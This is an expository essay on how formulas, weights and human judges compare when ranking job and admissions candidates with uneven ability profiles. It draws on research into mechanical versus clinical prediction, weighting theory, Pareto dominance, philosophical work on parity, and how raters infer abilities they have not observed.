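In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled 25 samples from 17 studies to measure the difference between formulas and human judges in hiring and university admissions. Formulas predicted job performance with an average validity of 0.44, compared with 0.28 for judges, and students' grades with 0.58, compared with 0.48. The researchers describe the result for job performance as an improvement of more than 50 per cent (0.44 is 57 per cent larger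 than 0.28).

That percentage can be translated into hiring results if predictions and performance follow the bell curve. If a firm hired the top-rated 30 per cent of its applicants, its hires would on average perform 0.51 standard deviations above the average applicant using the formula, and 0.32 above using the judges. Both methods still make many mistakes. Of two randomly chosen applicants, the judges would rank the better one higher about 59 per cent of the time, and the formula about 64.5 per cent.

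Part of the formula's advantage could come from how its weights were chosen. In four of the nine samples on job performance, researchers fitted the weights to the same people whose performance they were predicting, which makes a formula look better than it would with new applicants. The figure of 0.44 already includes one correction for this. The strictest correction lowers it to 0.40, reducing the improvement to 43 per cent, and removes the formula's smaller advantage in predicting promotion.

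The other five samples don't have this problem, because their formulas weighted every score equally. Across those five, the average validity, weighted by sample size, was about 0.32 for formulas and 0.22 for judges, an advantage of about 46 per cent for the formulas. So most of the advantage remains even when the formula is a plain average.

### A judge's hidden weights

A plain average can do better than an expert because experts do not treat all candidates alike. To measure this inconsistency, researchers can take a judge's overall ratings of many candidates and use regression to find the weights on the separate scores that best reproduce those ratings. These are the judge's implicit weights. Suppose they are one half each for mathematics and writing. The judge should then give U, who has +2 in mathematics and −1 in writing, an overall rating of 0.5. If the judge gives U 0.9, the weights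 do not explain the extra 0.4.

Leftovers may be noise or insight. The lens model, a standard way of analysing judgement, separates the two:

judge's validity = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

Rₑ is the validity of a formula with the best possible weights. G is the correlation between that formula's predictions and those from the judge's implicit weights. Rₛ is the judge's consistency, measured as the correlation between the judge's actual ratings and the ratings that the implicit weights would give. C is the correlation between the part of the judge's ratings that the implicit weights don't explain and the part of the outcome that the best formula doesn't predict. It is positive if the unexplained part of the ratings contains insight.

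For example, let Rₑ be 0.44, G be 0.9, Rₛ be 0.7 and C be zero. The judge's validity is then 0.28, the same as the judges' average for job performance. If the judge applied the same implicit weights to everyone, Rₛ would be 1 and the validity would rise to 0.40. With Rₛ still at 0.7, the judge would need a C of about 0.19 to reach 0.40. Kuncel and colleagues report that C is typically zero or very small, and that a formula built from a judge's own implicit weights consistently predicts better than the judge does.

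Inconsistent weighting is a bigger problem for uneven profiles. If a judge's weight on mathematics drifts between 0.4 and 0.6 from one candidate to the next, with the rest on writing, F always gets 0.6 because F's two scores are the same. U can get anything from 0.2 to 0.8, so whether U ranks above F would depend on the weight the judge happened to use for U.

### Experts against random weights

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested how much inconsistency harms judgment by comparing experts with formulas that used random weights. They used records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies, in samples of 231, 195 and 421. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed the candidates through interviews, group discussions, tests and other exercises. They had rated each candidate on seven dimensions, including communication, leadership and motivation,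 and then overall. The outcome was supervisors' ratings of job performance.

Yu and Kuncel replaced the overall rating with weighted sums of the seven ratings, drawing each weight at random between 0 and 0.5. The consistent version applied the same set of weights to every candidate in the sample, while the inconsistent version drew a new set for each candidate. They ran each version 10,000 times.

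| How the seven ratings were combined | Company A (231 people) | Company B, first sample (195) | Company B, second sample (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Random weights, same for everyone (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

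When the same set of random weights was used for everyone, it predicted performance better than the experts did in 77 per cent of runs at Company A and in every run for both samples at Company B. At Company B, the random weights' average validity was roughly twice the experts'.

The comparison with inconsistent random weights, which are redrawn for every candidate, is less clear. The experts were well ahead at Company A, but the average validities at Company B are nearly identical. Yu and Kuncel also report that the experts won 91.5 per cent of the runs in Company B's first sample. This is hard to reconcile with the averages, because two methods with the same average validity should each win about half the time. The safest reading is that the experts usually did better than these weights, but not by much at Company B.

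The psychologists' knowledge was in the seven ratings, which the random formulas also used. All the random weights were positive, so a better rating on any dimension always raised the total, and ratings of this kind usually rise and fall together. Under those conditions, the exact weights matter little.

Some of the apparent inconsistency may have been disagreement between psychologists. Each psychologist assessed about 8 to 14 of the candidates on average, which was too few for Yu and Kuncel to analyse the psychologists separately. If one always cared most about leadership and another about judgement, their pooled ratings would look erratic even if each had been consistent. Such disagreement would still harm candidates in a similar way, because an uneven candidate's result would depend on who did the assessment. The outcome was also a supervisor's opinion, which is open to halo, so the low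 validities in the table may partly reflect supervisors' errors.

### Extra weight on weaknesses

Judges may also treat uneven profiles differently on purpose. They might think a serious weakness should count for more than an equally large strength, whichever ability it is in. An ordinary weighted sum cannot express this because it fixes each ability's weight before anyone knows which score will be low.

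Ganzach (1997), in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, describes how to detect such rules by adding a term to the regression for the spread of a person's scores around their own average. A negative coefficient means the judge marks down uneven profiles and so gives extra weight to low scores, while a positive one means high scores get the extra weight. Suppose a judge averages two scores and then subtracts 0.2 times their spread, which is 1.5 for U and zero for F. F stays at 0.6 and U falls from 0.5 to 0.2. With two abilities, this is the same as giving 60 per cent of the weight to the lower score.

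Ganzach applied the method to 29 psychologists and trainees who had each used personality test scores to judge how psychotic 861 psychiatric patients were. The coefficient was positive on average, meaning that the judges gave extra weight to the scores that indicated the most disturbance. It was larger for the 13 experienced psychologists than for the 16 trainees. In an earlier study of child-abuse cases, Ganzach had found that experienced social workers instead gave extra weight to a family's strengths. He attributes the contrast to training, which taught psychologists to look for illness and social workers to look for resources.

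The ordinary weighted sum explained most of the explainable variation in the psychologists' judgements, and the scatter term added only about 1 percentage point. Experience made almost no difference to accuracy. The experts' judgements correlated with the hospital diagnoses at 0.285 and the trainees' at 0.281.

Some evidence suggests that people give extra weight to weaknesses when they rate others' work. Petersen, Kaplan and Samuels (2017), in *Further Evidence on the Negativity Bias in Performance Evaluation*, had participants evaluate two managers whose total results were equivalent. One had beaten every target, while the other had beaten half and missed half. Participants were biased against the manager with mixed results, even when they played the part of that manager. Brannick and Brannick (1989), in *Nonlinear and Noncompensatory Processes in Performance Evaluation*, had university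 staff judge profiles of untenured colleagues' research output. Most judges' ratings departed from a simple weighted sum, and many of those departures fit a rule under which strengths do not make up for weaknesses.

Whether an employer is accepting or rejecting applicants may also matter. Ganzach cites work by Shafir showing that people give more weight to good features when deciding what to accept and to bad features when deciding what to reject. Many employers first reject most applicants and then choose among the rest. If Shafir's finding applies to hiring, U's poor writing would hurt most in the first round, and U's mathematics would help most in the second, which U may not reach.

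### When one weakness should rule someone out

A cut-off rule rejects anyone who scores below a minimum on some dimension, however good their other scores are. It can be mechanical if the employer sets the minimum in advance and applies it to everyone.

A cut-off is right when a job needs every ability and nothing can make up for a missing one. An interpreter who understands French perfectly but can barely speak English is no use at an English-language conference. Performance in such a job depends on the weaker ability, so F is worth 0.6 and U is worth −1, regardless of U's talent for mathematics.

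A cut-off is a mistake when something else can make up for the weakness. A research group may have an editor who can fix U's reports but nobody else who can do U's mathematics. Cut-offs are also risky when the scores contain chance errors, especially if there are several cut-offs. For example, a rule might reject anyone who scores below −0.5 on any of five tests, each with a reliability of 0.8. If the errors on the tests are independent, a candidate whose long-run score is exactly average on all five has about a 13 per cent chance of failing each test and about a 51 per cent chance of failing at least one. An average of the five scores would have less than half the typical error of a single test.

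It is hard to learn from experience whether a job has such a minimum. Ganzach found no significant effect of scatter on the patients' hospital diagnoses in 861 cases. His test had less than a 10 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, so there may have been one. But, as he points out, if he couldn't find the effect with a statistical analysis of 861 cases, a clinician is unlikely to have found it by experience. An employer who sets a cut-off therefore needs a reason that comes from the work itself, as with the interpreter.

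### The broken leg

The best-known defence of holistic judgement comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, although his 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction, which started the modern debate, mostly favoured formulas. In his example, a formula that is right in most weeks predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Anyone with sense would ignore the formula, which does not include broken legs because they are too rare.

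Yu and Kuncel accept that experts sometimes notice such facts, but argue that this rarely makes them more accurate overall. The facts are rare by definition, so experts have few chances to gain from them and many chances to make ordinary mistakes. People also see them where there are none, because a warning sign makes a good story. Suppose 1 candidate in 50 has a real "broken leg", and an interviewer spots every one but also mistakenly sees one in 10% of the others. Among 1,000 candidates, she will overrule the formula correctly 20 times and wrongly 98 times. Overruling it improves her results only if each correct decision gains about five times as much as each wrong one loses.

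It seems that human judgement should help most with unusual profiles. Researchers fit formulas to ordinary people, very few of whom have a gap like U's. The combination may make U far better or worse at the job than a weighted sum predicts.

However, the analogy with the broken leg is weaker than it looks, because the cinema formula had no information about the leg, whereas a hiring formula already includes both of U's scores. The hiring formula may lack a rule for what those scores mean together, but the interviewer probably lacks one too. Everyone knows that a broken leg stops people from going to the cinema, but hardly anyone has watched enough people like U to know how they turn out. Meijer and colleagues cite research suggesting that intuition becomes skilled only where outcomes are fairly predictable and people can learn from them. In hiring, feedback is often late, incomplete or absent.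 U's rarity is therefore a reason to trust both the formula and the interviewer less.

Interviewers have the strongest case for overruling the formula when they have learned something new and specific. If U wrote the essay with a fever, or in a third language, the −1 is probably too low, and the interviewer can explain why. "U seems like a genius" is a much weaker reason because it mostly restates the mathematics score.

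### Judges who overrule formulas

Dawes and colleagues describe studies in which people saw a formula's answer and could depart from it. In the few settings studied, they did worse than the formula alone. In one experiment, participants had to pick the winners of a baseball award. The experimenters told them, correctly, that the candidate whose team had finished higher in the league had won 70 per cent of the time. Always following that rule would have given 14 correct answers. Baseball experts and non-experts both averaged fewer than 14, and the experts did worse, apparently because they used the rule less often. In a similar 1968 study by Goldberg, clinicians who had a simple rule for telling psychosis from neurosis were less accurate than the rule alone.

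This evidence is old and limited, and neither study focused on unusual cases. Overruling a formula could still improve judgments of people with uneven profiles, even if it makes judgments worse on average.

Dawes came closer to testing that in the University of Oregon's psychology department. He had found that a formula could have screened out 55 per cent of the applicants the admissions committee rejected, without losing anyone the committee accepted. He then told his colleagues that they would see only applicants who had passed this screen, but he secretly included those who had failed it and seemed to have a particular strength that their grades and test scores did not show. His colleagues did not notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. Dawes et al. explain that for every such applicant there was another with a comparable strength and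 better scores.

The experiment shows that the screen saved work without changing the committee's decisions, but not whether those decisions were right. The low scorers with special strengths were never admitted, so nobody knows how they would have done. Most research on selection has a similar gap, because employers can measure job performance only for the people they hire. If employers tend to reject uneven candidates, the data used to fit formulas will contain few of them.

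Judges have sometimes done better than formulas when they had more information. Dawes and colleagues mention an intensive-care specialist who had examined the patients in person and predicted better than the APACHE-II scoring system. A later version of the system predicted survival better than such specialists did. This suggests that people are valuable for collecting information, and that a formula should use what they find where possible.

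Few professionals are willing to let a formula make the whole decision. Kuncel and colleagues cite a 1987 survey in which only 2 per cent of people who assessed job candidates individually used purely mechanical methods. One compromise, which Meijer and colleagues call mechanical synthesis, is to have the interviewer rate each candidate overall and add that rating to the formula as one more score. An interviewer who sees something special in U can then raise U's total, but only by as much as the same rating would raise anyone else's. According to Meijer and colleagues, this generally doesn't change the quality of decisions unless the overall rating gets a large weight, and interviewers feel more in control.

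Kuncel and colleagues also suggest that experts who depart from a formula should write down why, so that someone can later check whether they were right. This would be especially useful for candidates with uneven abilities, because records kept over many years, or shared between firms, could show whether the exceptions made for them were good decisions.

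## Why the rank of an uneven profile depends on the weights

A formula treats every candidate alike, but someone has to choose its weights. Candidate F, who scores +0.6 in both mathematics and writing, gets 0.6 under any weights that sum to one. Candidate U, who scores +2 in mathematics and −1 in writing, gets 0.5 with equal weights. U gets 1.1 if mathematics counts for 0.7 and writing for 0.3, and −0.1 if those weights are swapped.

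If w is the weight on mathematics, U's composite is 2w − (1 − w), or 3w − 1, which exceeds F's 0.6 when w is above about 0.53. The coefficient of w is 3 because that is the gap between U's two scores. If the gap were 1, the same change in weights would change the composite by only a third as much.

Among 1,000 applicants whose two abilities follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.6, F would rank about 255th with either of the unequal weightings. U would rank about 114th with the first and about 544th with the second.

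Two raters can therefore rank F and U in opposite orders even if both know the candidates' abilities perfectly and apply their own weights without the inconsistency that real judges show. More evidence about the candidates would not resolve the disagreement, because the raters disagree about how much each ability matters for the job.

### When the weights hardly matter

A classic result in psychometrics seems to make the choice of weights a minor problem. Wilks (1938), in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*, proved that with enough positively correlated measures, almost any two sets of weights produce nearly the same composite score. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, concluded that unequal weights are rarely worth using when the only goal is prediction.

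A short derivation shows why. Suppose two raters use weights aᵢ and bᵢ, each set summing to one, on standard scores that all correlate at r. The covariance of their composites is the sum of every product aᵢbⱼ, multiplied by 1 when i and j are the same ability and by r when they are different. All those products together add up to 1, so the covariance is r + (1 − r)Σaᵢbᵢ. The variances work the same way, which gives

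correlation between composites = [r + (1 − r)Σaᵢbᵢ] / √([r + (1 − r)Σaᵢ²] × [r + (1 − r)Σbᵢ²])

With many abilities, each weight is small, so the sums of products are also small and r is much larger than they are. If two raters each pick ten weights at random between 0 and 1 and then scale them to sum to one, their composites typically correlate at about 0.98 when r is 0.6. When r is zero, the correlation depends only on the sums of products. It is then about 0.75, and adding more abilities doesn't raise it.

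The next table applies the formula to two abilities and two raters who disagree strongly about the weights. One uses 0.8 and 0.2, and the other uses 0.2 and 0.8. The last column gives the share of all pairs of people whom the two raters would put in opposite orders. It assumes the bell curve, under which this share is arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between the raters' composites.

| Correlation between the two abilities | Correlation between the two composites | Pairs of people in opposite orders |
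|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 16% |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 19% |
| 0.29 | 0.67 | 27% |
| 0 | 0.47 | 34% |
| −0.3 | 0.20 | 44% |

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, noted that Wilks considered only positive correlations, and thought the result held as long as the correlations were not negative. He showed that for two uncorrelated measures, a composite with weights of 1 and 2 correlates at 0.80 with one with weights of 2 and 1. But even a correlation of 0.80 puts about one pair of people in five in opposite orders, and with weights of 4 and 1 against 1 and 4, the correlation falls to the 0.47 in the table. So the result is unreliable for uncorrelated abilities if the raters' weights differ much. With one exception, it is safe when there are many abilities, they all correlate clearly positively, and nobody gives any of them a negative weight.

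### Disagreements that are not random

Wainer offered a theorem to show how little equal weights lose. It concerns k uncorrelated predictors whose best weights lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Giving all of them 0.5 instead, he argued, costs on average less than k/96 of the variation in the outcome. (The average squared error in such weights is in fact 1/48, so the cost is twice that.)

Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, showed that the theorem covers at most three predictors. An uncorrelated predictor explains a share of the outcome's variance equal to the square of its weight. If unequal weights average 0.5, their squares average more than 0.25, so four such predictors would explain more than 100% of the variance, which is impossible.

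Rozeboom did not deny that equal weights usually do well, but he argued that this result is an average over haphazard weights and that particular weights can do much worse, depending on the pattern of correlations.

Suppose an employer gives ten tests, five of skill with numbers and five of skill with people. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.74, and tests of different kinds at 0.29. Two raters each put 80 per cent of the weight on their five favourite tests and 20 per cent on the other five. If they pick their favourites at random, their composite scores typically correlate at about 0.97. If one favours all the number tests and the other all the people tests, the correlation is 0.71. Real disagreements tend to be of the second sort. Many managers argue about whether a job is mainly technical or mainly about dealing with people, but they rarely argue for an arbitrary mix of tests.

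Shortlists make the weights matter more. *The Pareto Best and the Curse of Doom*, a 2024 essay on the web forum LessWrong, mentions that students at a university can seem good at either mathematics or verbal reasoning but not both, because the university admitted them on their combined score. Among students with similar totals, one can score higher on one part only by scoring lower on the other.

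The same thing happens when an employer shortlists the top 5 per cent of applicants on an equally weighted composite. If mathematics and writing correlate at 0.6 among all applicants, they correlate at about −0.29 on the shortlist. The composites of the two raters in the table correlate at 0.83 across all applicants but at only about 0.21 on the shortlist. The weights therefore matter a great deal for the final choice, even though they hardly affect which applicants are obviously unsuitable.

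Even when two composite scores correlate at 0.98, about one in six of the people in the top 5 per cent on the first would miss the top 5 per cent on the second. At a correlation of 0.83, nearly half would. This counts against *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998), which argues that an employer who hires from the top of a list downwards need not worry about weights, because the order stays almost constant.

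### Dominance, and why it becomes rare

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. If one profile is at least as high as another on every dimension and higher on at least one, its composite is higher under any positive weights, so raters who disagree about the weights can still agree on which profile ranks higher.

Dominance becomes rare as the number of abilities grows. With k independent abilities, the first of two random people has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of being better on all of them, and the second has the same chance. The chance that one dominates the other is therefore 2¹⁻ᵏ, which is 50 per cent for two abilities and about 0.2 per cent for ten.

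Human abilities are correlated, which makes it more likely that one of two people is better at all of them. If abilities follow a bell curve and every pair correlates at 0.5, the probability is 2/(k + 1) for k abilities, or 67 per cent for two and 18 per cent for ten. The figure for ten is about 90 times what it would be if the abilities were independent. This is why people can often say that one person is simply more able than another.

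Dominance decides far more comparisons for F than for U. With a correlation of 0.6 between mathematics and writing, F dominates about 60 per cent of people and about 15 per cent dominate F, so only the comparisons with the remaining quarter depend on the weights. U dominates about 16 per cent and only about 2 per cent dominate U, which leaves 82 per cent who could rank above or below U depending on the weights.

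In a large group, the share of people who are dominated, meaning that someone else is better than them at every ability, falls from nearly all to almost none as the number of abilities grows. Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, found that for n people and independent abilities measured on a continuous scale, this change happens when the number of abilities is around the natural logarithm of n, which is about 23 for the world's eight billion people. Their formulas imply that with two abilities, only about 23 people in the world would not be dominated. With ten abilities, the number would be about 6.5 million, still less than 0.1 per cent, and with 23 it would be about four billion.

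Computer scientists meet the same problem when a program searches for designs that are good in several respects. *Balancing Pareto Front exploration of Non-dominated Tournament Genetic Algorithm (B-NTGA)* (2024) cites results in which fewer than 5 per cent of solutions were undominated with two objectives, about half with seven, and over 99 per cent with twenty. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) explains that dominance is little help in choosing which solutions to keep when so many are undominated. An employer using a twenty-item rating form has much the same problem, though it is milder because human abilities are correlated.

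### Rare combinations are easy to find, but few are worth much

The same mathematics can encourage someone choosing a career. *Being the (Pareto) Best in the World*, the LessWrong essay to which the 2024 one replies, argues that it is very hard to become the world's best at proteomics (the study of proteins) or at macroeconomic modelling, but much easier to reach a combination of skill in the two that nobody beats in both. Economists call the set of such combinations the Pareto frontier, hence the title. A hundred specialities have only a hundred best practitioners, but they form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, each with its own frontier.

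The figure of 23 people in the world suggests that the frontier for any one pair of skills is not easy to reach. The essay's argument works better as advice to look for a pair that few people have tried.

The essay names two limits. One is elbow room. If one person is slightly better than you at statistics and slightly worse at gerontology, and another is the reverse, you are undominated but are the best choice for hardly any problems. The other is how many useful problems need the combination. Somebody may well be on the frontier of table tennis and sprinting, but few people need both from the same person.

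*The Pareto Best and the Curse of Doom* considers the people who need work that requires an unusual combination of skills. Its author often can't find clear instructions for home repairs, because producing them requires someone who can both repair things and write. An organisation might need an acrobat who knows American contract law and can make discoveries in graph theory, and there may be no such person. Teams can often supply the missing skill, which is why software start-ups typically have one technical founder and one business founder. The essay adds that one person with both skills is better placed to notice when combining them would make a problem easy.

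So an employer shouldn't give a candidate extra credit just for being unusual. U's profile is so rare partly because U writes badly, which doesn't help any employer.

### When adding up is the wrong rule

Choosing weights settles the ranking only if the scores should be added, and sometimes they should be multiplied. Suppose a consulting project succeeds only if the calculations are right and the client understands the report. One consultant gets each part right 70 per cent of the time. Another gets the calculations right 95 per cent of the time but writes a report the client understands only 30 per cent of the time. If the two parts are independent, the first consultant succeeds in 49 per cent of projects and the second in 28.5 per cent, although their simple averages are only 7.5 points apart. Improving the second consultant's writing by five points would raise their success rate by 4.75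 points, while improving their calculations by five points, to 100 per cent, would raise it by only 1.5.

Adding up the scores on several dimensions can give totals that correlate highly with the true values over a whole set of cases, yet are far off for the uneven ones. Dawes reports an experiment in which Yntema and Torgerson gave ellipses a value that depended on size, elongation and greyness, by multiplying each pair of the three numbers and adding the products. The sum of the three numbers correlated at 0.97 with the true values. But under that rule, an ellipse with the numbers 5, 5 and 5 is worth 75, while one with 7, 7 and 1 is worth 63, even though both sets of numbers add up to 15.

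Dawes also says that adding up scores works well only if a higher score on each ability goes with a better result, whatever the other scores are. Persuasiveness in a financial adviser doesn't meet this condition, because an adviser with poor judgement does more damage if he or she is persuasive. No fixed weight on persuasiveness is therefore right both for advisers with good judgement and for those with poor judgement.

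In the extreme case, a job has a minimum requirement and only the weakest ability counts, as with an interpreter who must speak both languages. Researchers who rank countries must also choose how far a strength can make up for a weakness. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) compares methods on several countries, including one with a high income and a near-zero environmental score. That country ranks first when a statistical technique sets the weights from how the scores vary together, and last or nearly last under most methods that limit how far strengths can offset weaknesses. In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), the choice of weights and averaging method mainly affected countries in the middle ranks.

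### Neither better, worse nor equal

Every rule so far produces a ranking once someone adopts it, but some philosophers doubt that there is always a ranking to find. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. She insists that a comparison needs a "covering consideration", such as creativity or philosophical talent, because one person can be better than another only in some respect. But she thinks that even when everyone agrees on the respect, two people may be unequal without either being better.

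In one of her examples, a hiring committee has to decide whether Aye or Bea has shown more philosophical talent. The members read everything, consult widely, and conclude that neither has shown more than the other. If that meant Aye and Bea were exactly equal, the slightest improvement in Aye's work would put Aye ahead, but it seems that it might not. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

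A range of weights can reproduce the committee's view, but a single set cannot. F and U tie only when the weight on mathematics is exactly 8/15, and any improvement in U's mathematics then breaks the tie. If the committee instead regards any weight on mathematics from 0.4 to 0.7 as reasonable, U's composite runs from 0.2 to 1.1, on both sides of F's 0.6. Raising U's mathematics from 2 to 2.1 changes the range to 0.24 to 1.17. The improved U dominates the old one but still ranks above F under some of the reasonable weights and below F under others.

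The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* surveys several ways philosophers explain such cases. Some say that one candidate is better or the two are equal, but we don't know which. On that view, there is a right set of weights even if nobody can find it. Others, such as John Broome, say that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, and that hard cases are borderline. A third group says the candidates are incomparable. Chang argues that they are comparable but stand in a fourth relation, besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par.

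To support it, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one called Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. One small change in one respect surely can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Mozart must therefore be comparable with each sculptor back up the series, including Michelangelo.

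Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument has the same form as the ancient paradox in which a single grain must be a heap because removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap. He argues that if "comparable" is vague, the series probably relies on the same faulty reasoning, and if it is precise, the argument assumes what it has to prove. The objection seems serious. Chang has also accepted that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, so the case for a fourth relation needs further support.

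A rater doesn't have to settle this. On Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, as the encyclopedia describes it, two things are on a par when it is reasonable to prefer either one. Something close to that is true of F and U on most of these views, and even someone who believes there is a hidden right answer has to admit they don't know it.

### What a rater can truthfully report

A rater can still compare U and F without choosing weights. U is far ahead of F in mathematics and far behind in writing. Under a weighted sum, U ranks higher if mathematics counts for more than about 53 per cent, and F ranks higher if it counts for less. Both statements are true whatever the reader wants from the candidate, and a manager can see from the second that the choice depends on how much mathematics should count. "F is slightly better overall" is true only under weights that the manager may not share.

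Dawes describes a public dispute that was resolved by separating the question of which qualities matter from the question of how each option rates on them. In 1974 the Denver police wanted new handgun bullets that would be more likely to stop someone from shooting back. Opponents said the bullets would cause worse injuries. Both sides hired ballistics experts and argued about which bullet was best. The researchers Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers which qualities mattered, and asked the experts only to rate each bullet on those qualities. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. They found a bullet that was more effective than the standard one and also less likely to cause serious injury or endanger bystanders. Because it was better on all three qualities, it dominated the standard bullet, and people could prefer it without agreeing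 on weights. The city council accepted it.

Weights did affect which of the better bullets ranked first. Only eight bullets were undominated on stopping power and harm, and any positive weights would have put one of those eight first. Hammond and Adelman gave equal weight to stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The experts' ratings of the last two were almost perfectly correlated, so avoiding harm got about two thirds of the total weight.

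An employer can also change the ranking by accident, by splitting one skill into two. If the form lists mathematics and writing with equal weights, F beats U by 0.6 to 0.5. Suppose it instead lists algebra, statistics and writing with equal weights. If U scores +2 in algebra and statistics and −1 in writing, while F scores +0.6 in everything, U beats F by 1.0 to 0.6. So a rater who reports an equally weighted total should also report what is on the list, and why mathematics has two lines and writing has one.

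## How people guess the abilities they have not seen

Few employers can observe every ability a job needs. An interviewer who sets a mathematics test and then chats to the candidate for half an hour learns almost nothing about how the candidate writes. Most interviewers guess at the abilities they haven't seen, often without noticing. This differs from the halo effect, which distorts ratings even of abilities the rater has evidence about.

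### The best guess and its limits

With the correlation of 0.6 assumed so far, the best guess of someone's writing score is 0.6 times their mathematics score, with a typical error of 0.8. Candidate F scores +0.6 in both, so the guess for writing is +0.36, which is 0.24 too low. Candidate U scores +2 in mathematics and −1 in writing, so the guess is +1.2, which is 2.2 too high, or 2.75 times the typical error. Only about 1 in 340 people as good at mathematics as U write that badly.

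An employer who saw only U's writing would make a bigger mistake in the other direction. The best guess for someone at −1 in writing is −0.6 in mathematics, which is 2.6 below U's real score. Two employers could hold opposite opinions of U only because they saw different abilities.

Assuming that U's writing is average would have given an error of 1 instead of 2.2. Assuming average writing would be more accurate for about 23 per cent of people at +2 in mathematics. The correlation gives a closer guess for the other 77 per cent, so it is still worth using when there is no other evidence. But its errors are largest for people with the rarest profiles, and an employer can't identify them without looking at their writing.

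Seeing more of a candidate's other abilities helps less than one might expect. Suppose an employer knows a candidate's scores on k abilities, and that these abilities and writing all correlate with one another at r. Together, the k scores explain this share of the variation in writing:

kr² / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.6, knowing five abilities instead of one reduces the typical error from 0.8 to 0.69, and knowing more cannot reduce it below 0.63. A single writing test with a reliability of 0.8 reduces the error for writing to 0.45. An employer who cares about writing should therefore ask for a writing sample rather than hold another interview about something else.

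### Beliefs about which traits go together

Hardly any raters know the real correlations, so they rely on what psychologists call an implicit personality theory, a set of beliefs about which traits go together. *Managing an Agent's Self-Presentational Strategies During an Interaction* traces this research back to Solomon Asch. Rosenberg and colleagues later found that people's judgements of others vary mainly along two dimensions. One runs from intellectually good traits, such as skilful, to intellectually bad ones, such as foolish, and the other runs from socially good traits, such as sociable, to socially bad ones, such as cold. Researchers now usually call these competence and warmth. According to Wojciszke and colleagues, the two account for almost 82 per cent of the variation in people's overall impressions of others they know well.

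Shoppers have similar theories about products. Many believe, for example, that expensive products are better and that reliable ones come with longer warranties.

If the true correlation between two abilities is r and the rater assumes it is b, the average squared error of the rater's guesses, in standard scores, is 1 − r² + (b − r)², where (b − r)² is the error added by the wrong belief.

| Correlation the rater assumes | Average squared error if the true correlation is 0.29 | Average squared error if it is 0.6 |
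|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.26 | 1.45 |
| 0 (always guesses the average) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 1.29 | 0.73 |

When two abilities are positively correlated, a rater who assumes a correlation between them guesses better as long as the assumed value is positive and less than twice the true one. This leaves less room for error when the abilities are only weakly related. Numerical and spatial abilities, for example, correlate at only 0.29 with abilities that deal with people. A rater who knows that good mathematicians usually write fairly well, and assumes they are just as likely to understand people, guesses slightly less accurately than one who ignores mathematical ability.

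### When strength in one area suggests weakness in another

People also make the opposite assumption, that a strength in one area comes with a weakness in another, as in the stereotype of the brilliant scientist who is hopeless with people. Psychologists call this compensation and have studied it mostly in judgments of warmth and competence. In *Fundamental dimensions of social judgment*, Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues (2005) varied how good targets seemed on one of these dimensions and measured how people rated them on the other. The targets that seemed better on the first were generally rated worse on the second.

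In a later experiment in *The many faces of compensation*, about 60 participants rated two groups, one of which the researchers had made to seem warmer. The warmer group scored 4.57 for warmth and 3.56 for competence, while the colder one scored 2.32 and 4.23. Each extra point of warmth went with a competence rating about 0.3 points lower. A rater who assumed the same pattern for two abilities that actually correlate at 0.29 would have an average squared error of 1.26, and would do better not to guess at all.

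A compensatory guess can also affect which evidence people collect. In *A question of compensation* (2009), participants learned that one group was higher than another in either warmth or competence, then chose questions to ask both groups about the other quality. They preferred to ask the higher group negative questions and the lower group positive ones. An interviewer who does this with U may learn a lot about U's weaknesses and little about any other strengths.

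Shoppers compensate too. Chernev (2007), in *Jack of All Trades or Master of One*, showed 227 students products such as toothpaste. One toothpaste prevented cavities, another whitened teeth, and a third did both. The descriptions of the first and third used the same words about cavities. The table gives ratings out of nine for the first quality in each pair (cavity prevention for toothpaste), averaged over five kinds of product.

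| Products shown together | Specialist in this quality | Specialist in the other quality | All-in-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two specialists | 7.10 | 3.50 | – |
| Specialist in this quality, all-in-one | 7.55 | – | 6.23 |
| Specialist in the other quality, all-in-one | – | 2.61 | 7.24 |
| All three | 7.59 | 2.93 | 6.21 |

The students rated the all-in-one products a full point lower when a specialist product was next to them. No single rating was wrong, because the students couldn't know how well any of these imaginary products worked. But an all-in-one toothpaste doesn't get worse at preventing cavities because a specialist toothpaste is next to it on the shelf. The students also rated the specialist products better at their own function, and worse at the other one, when an all-in-one product was next to them.

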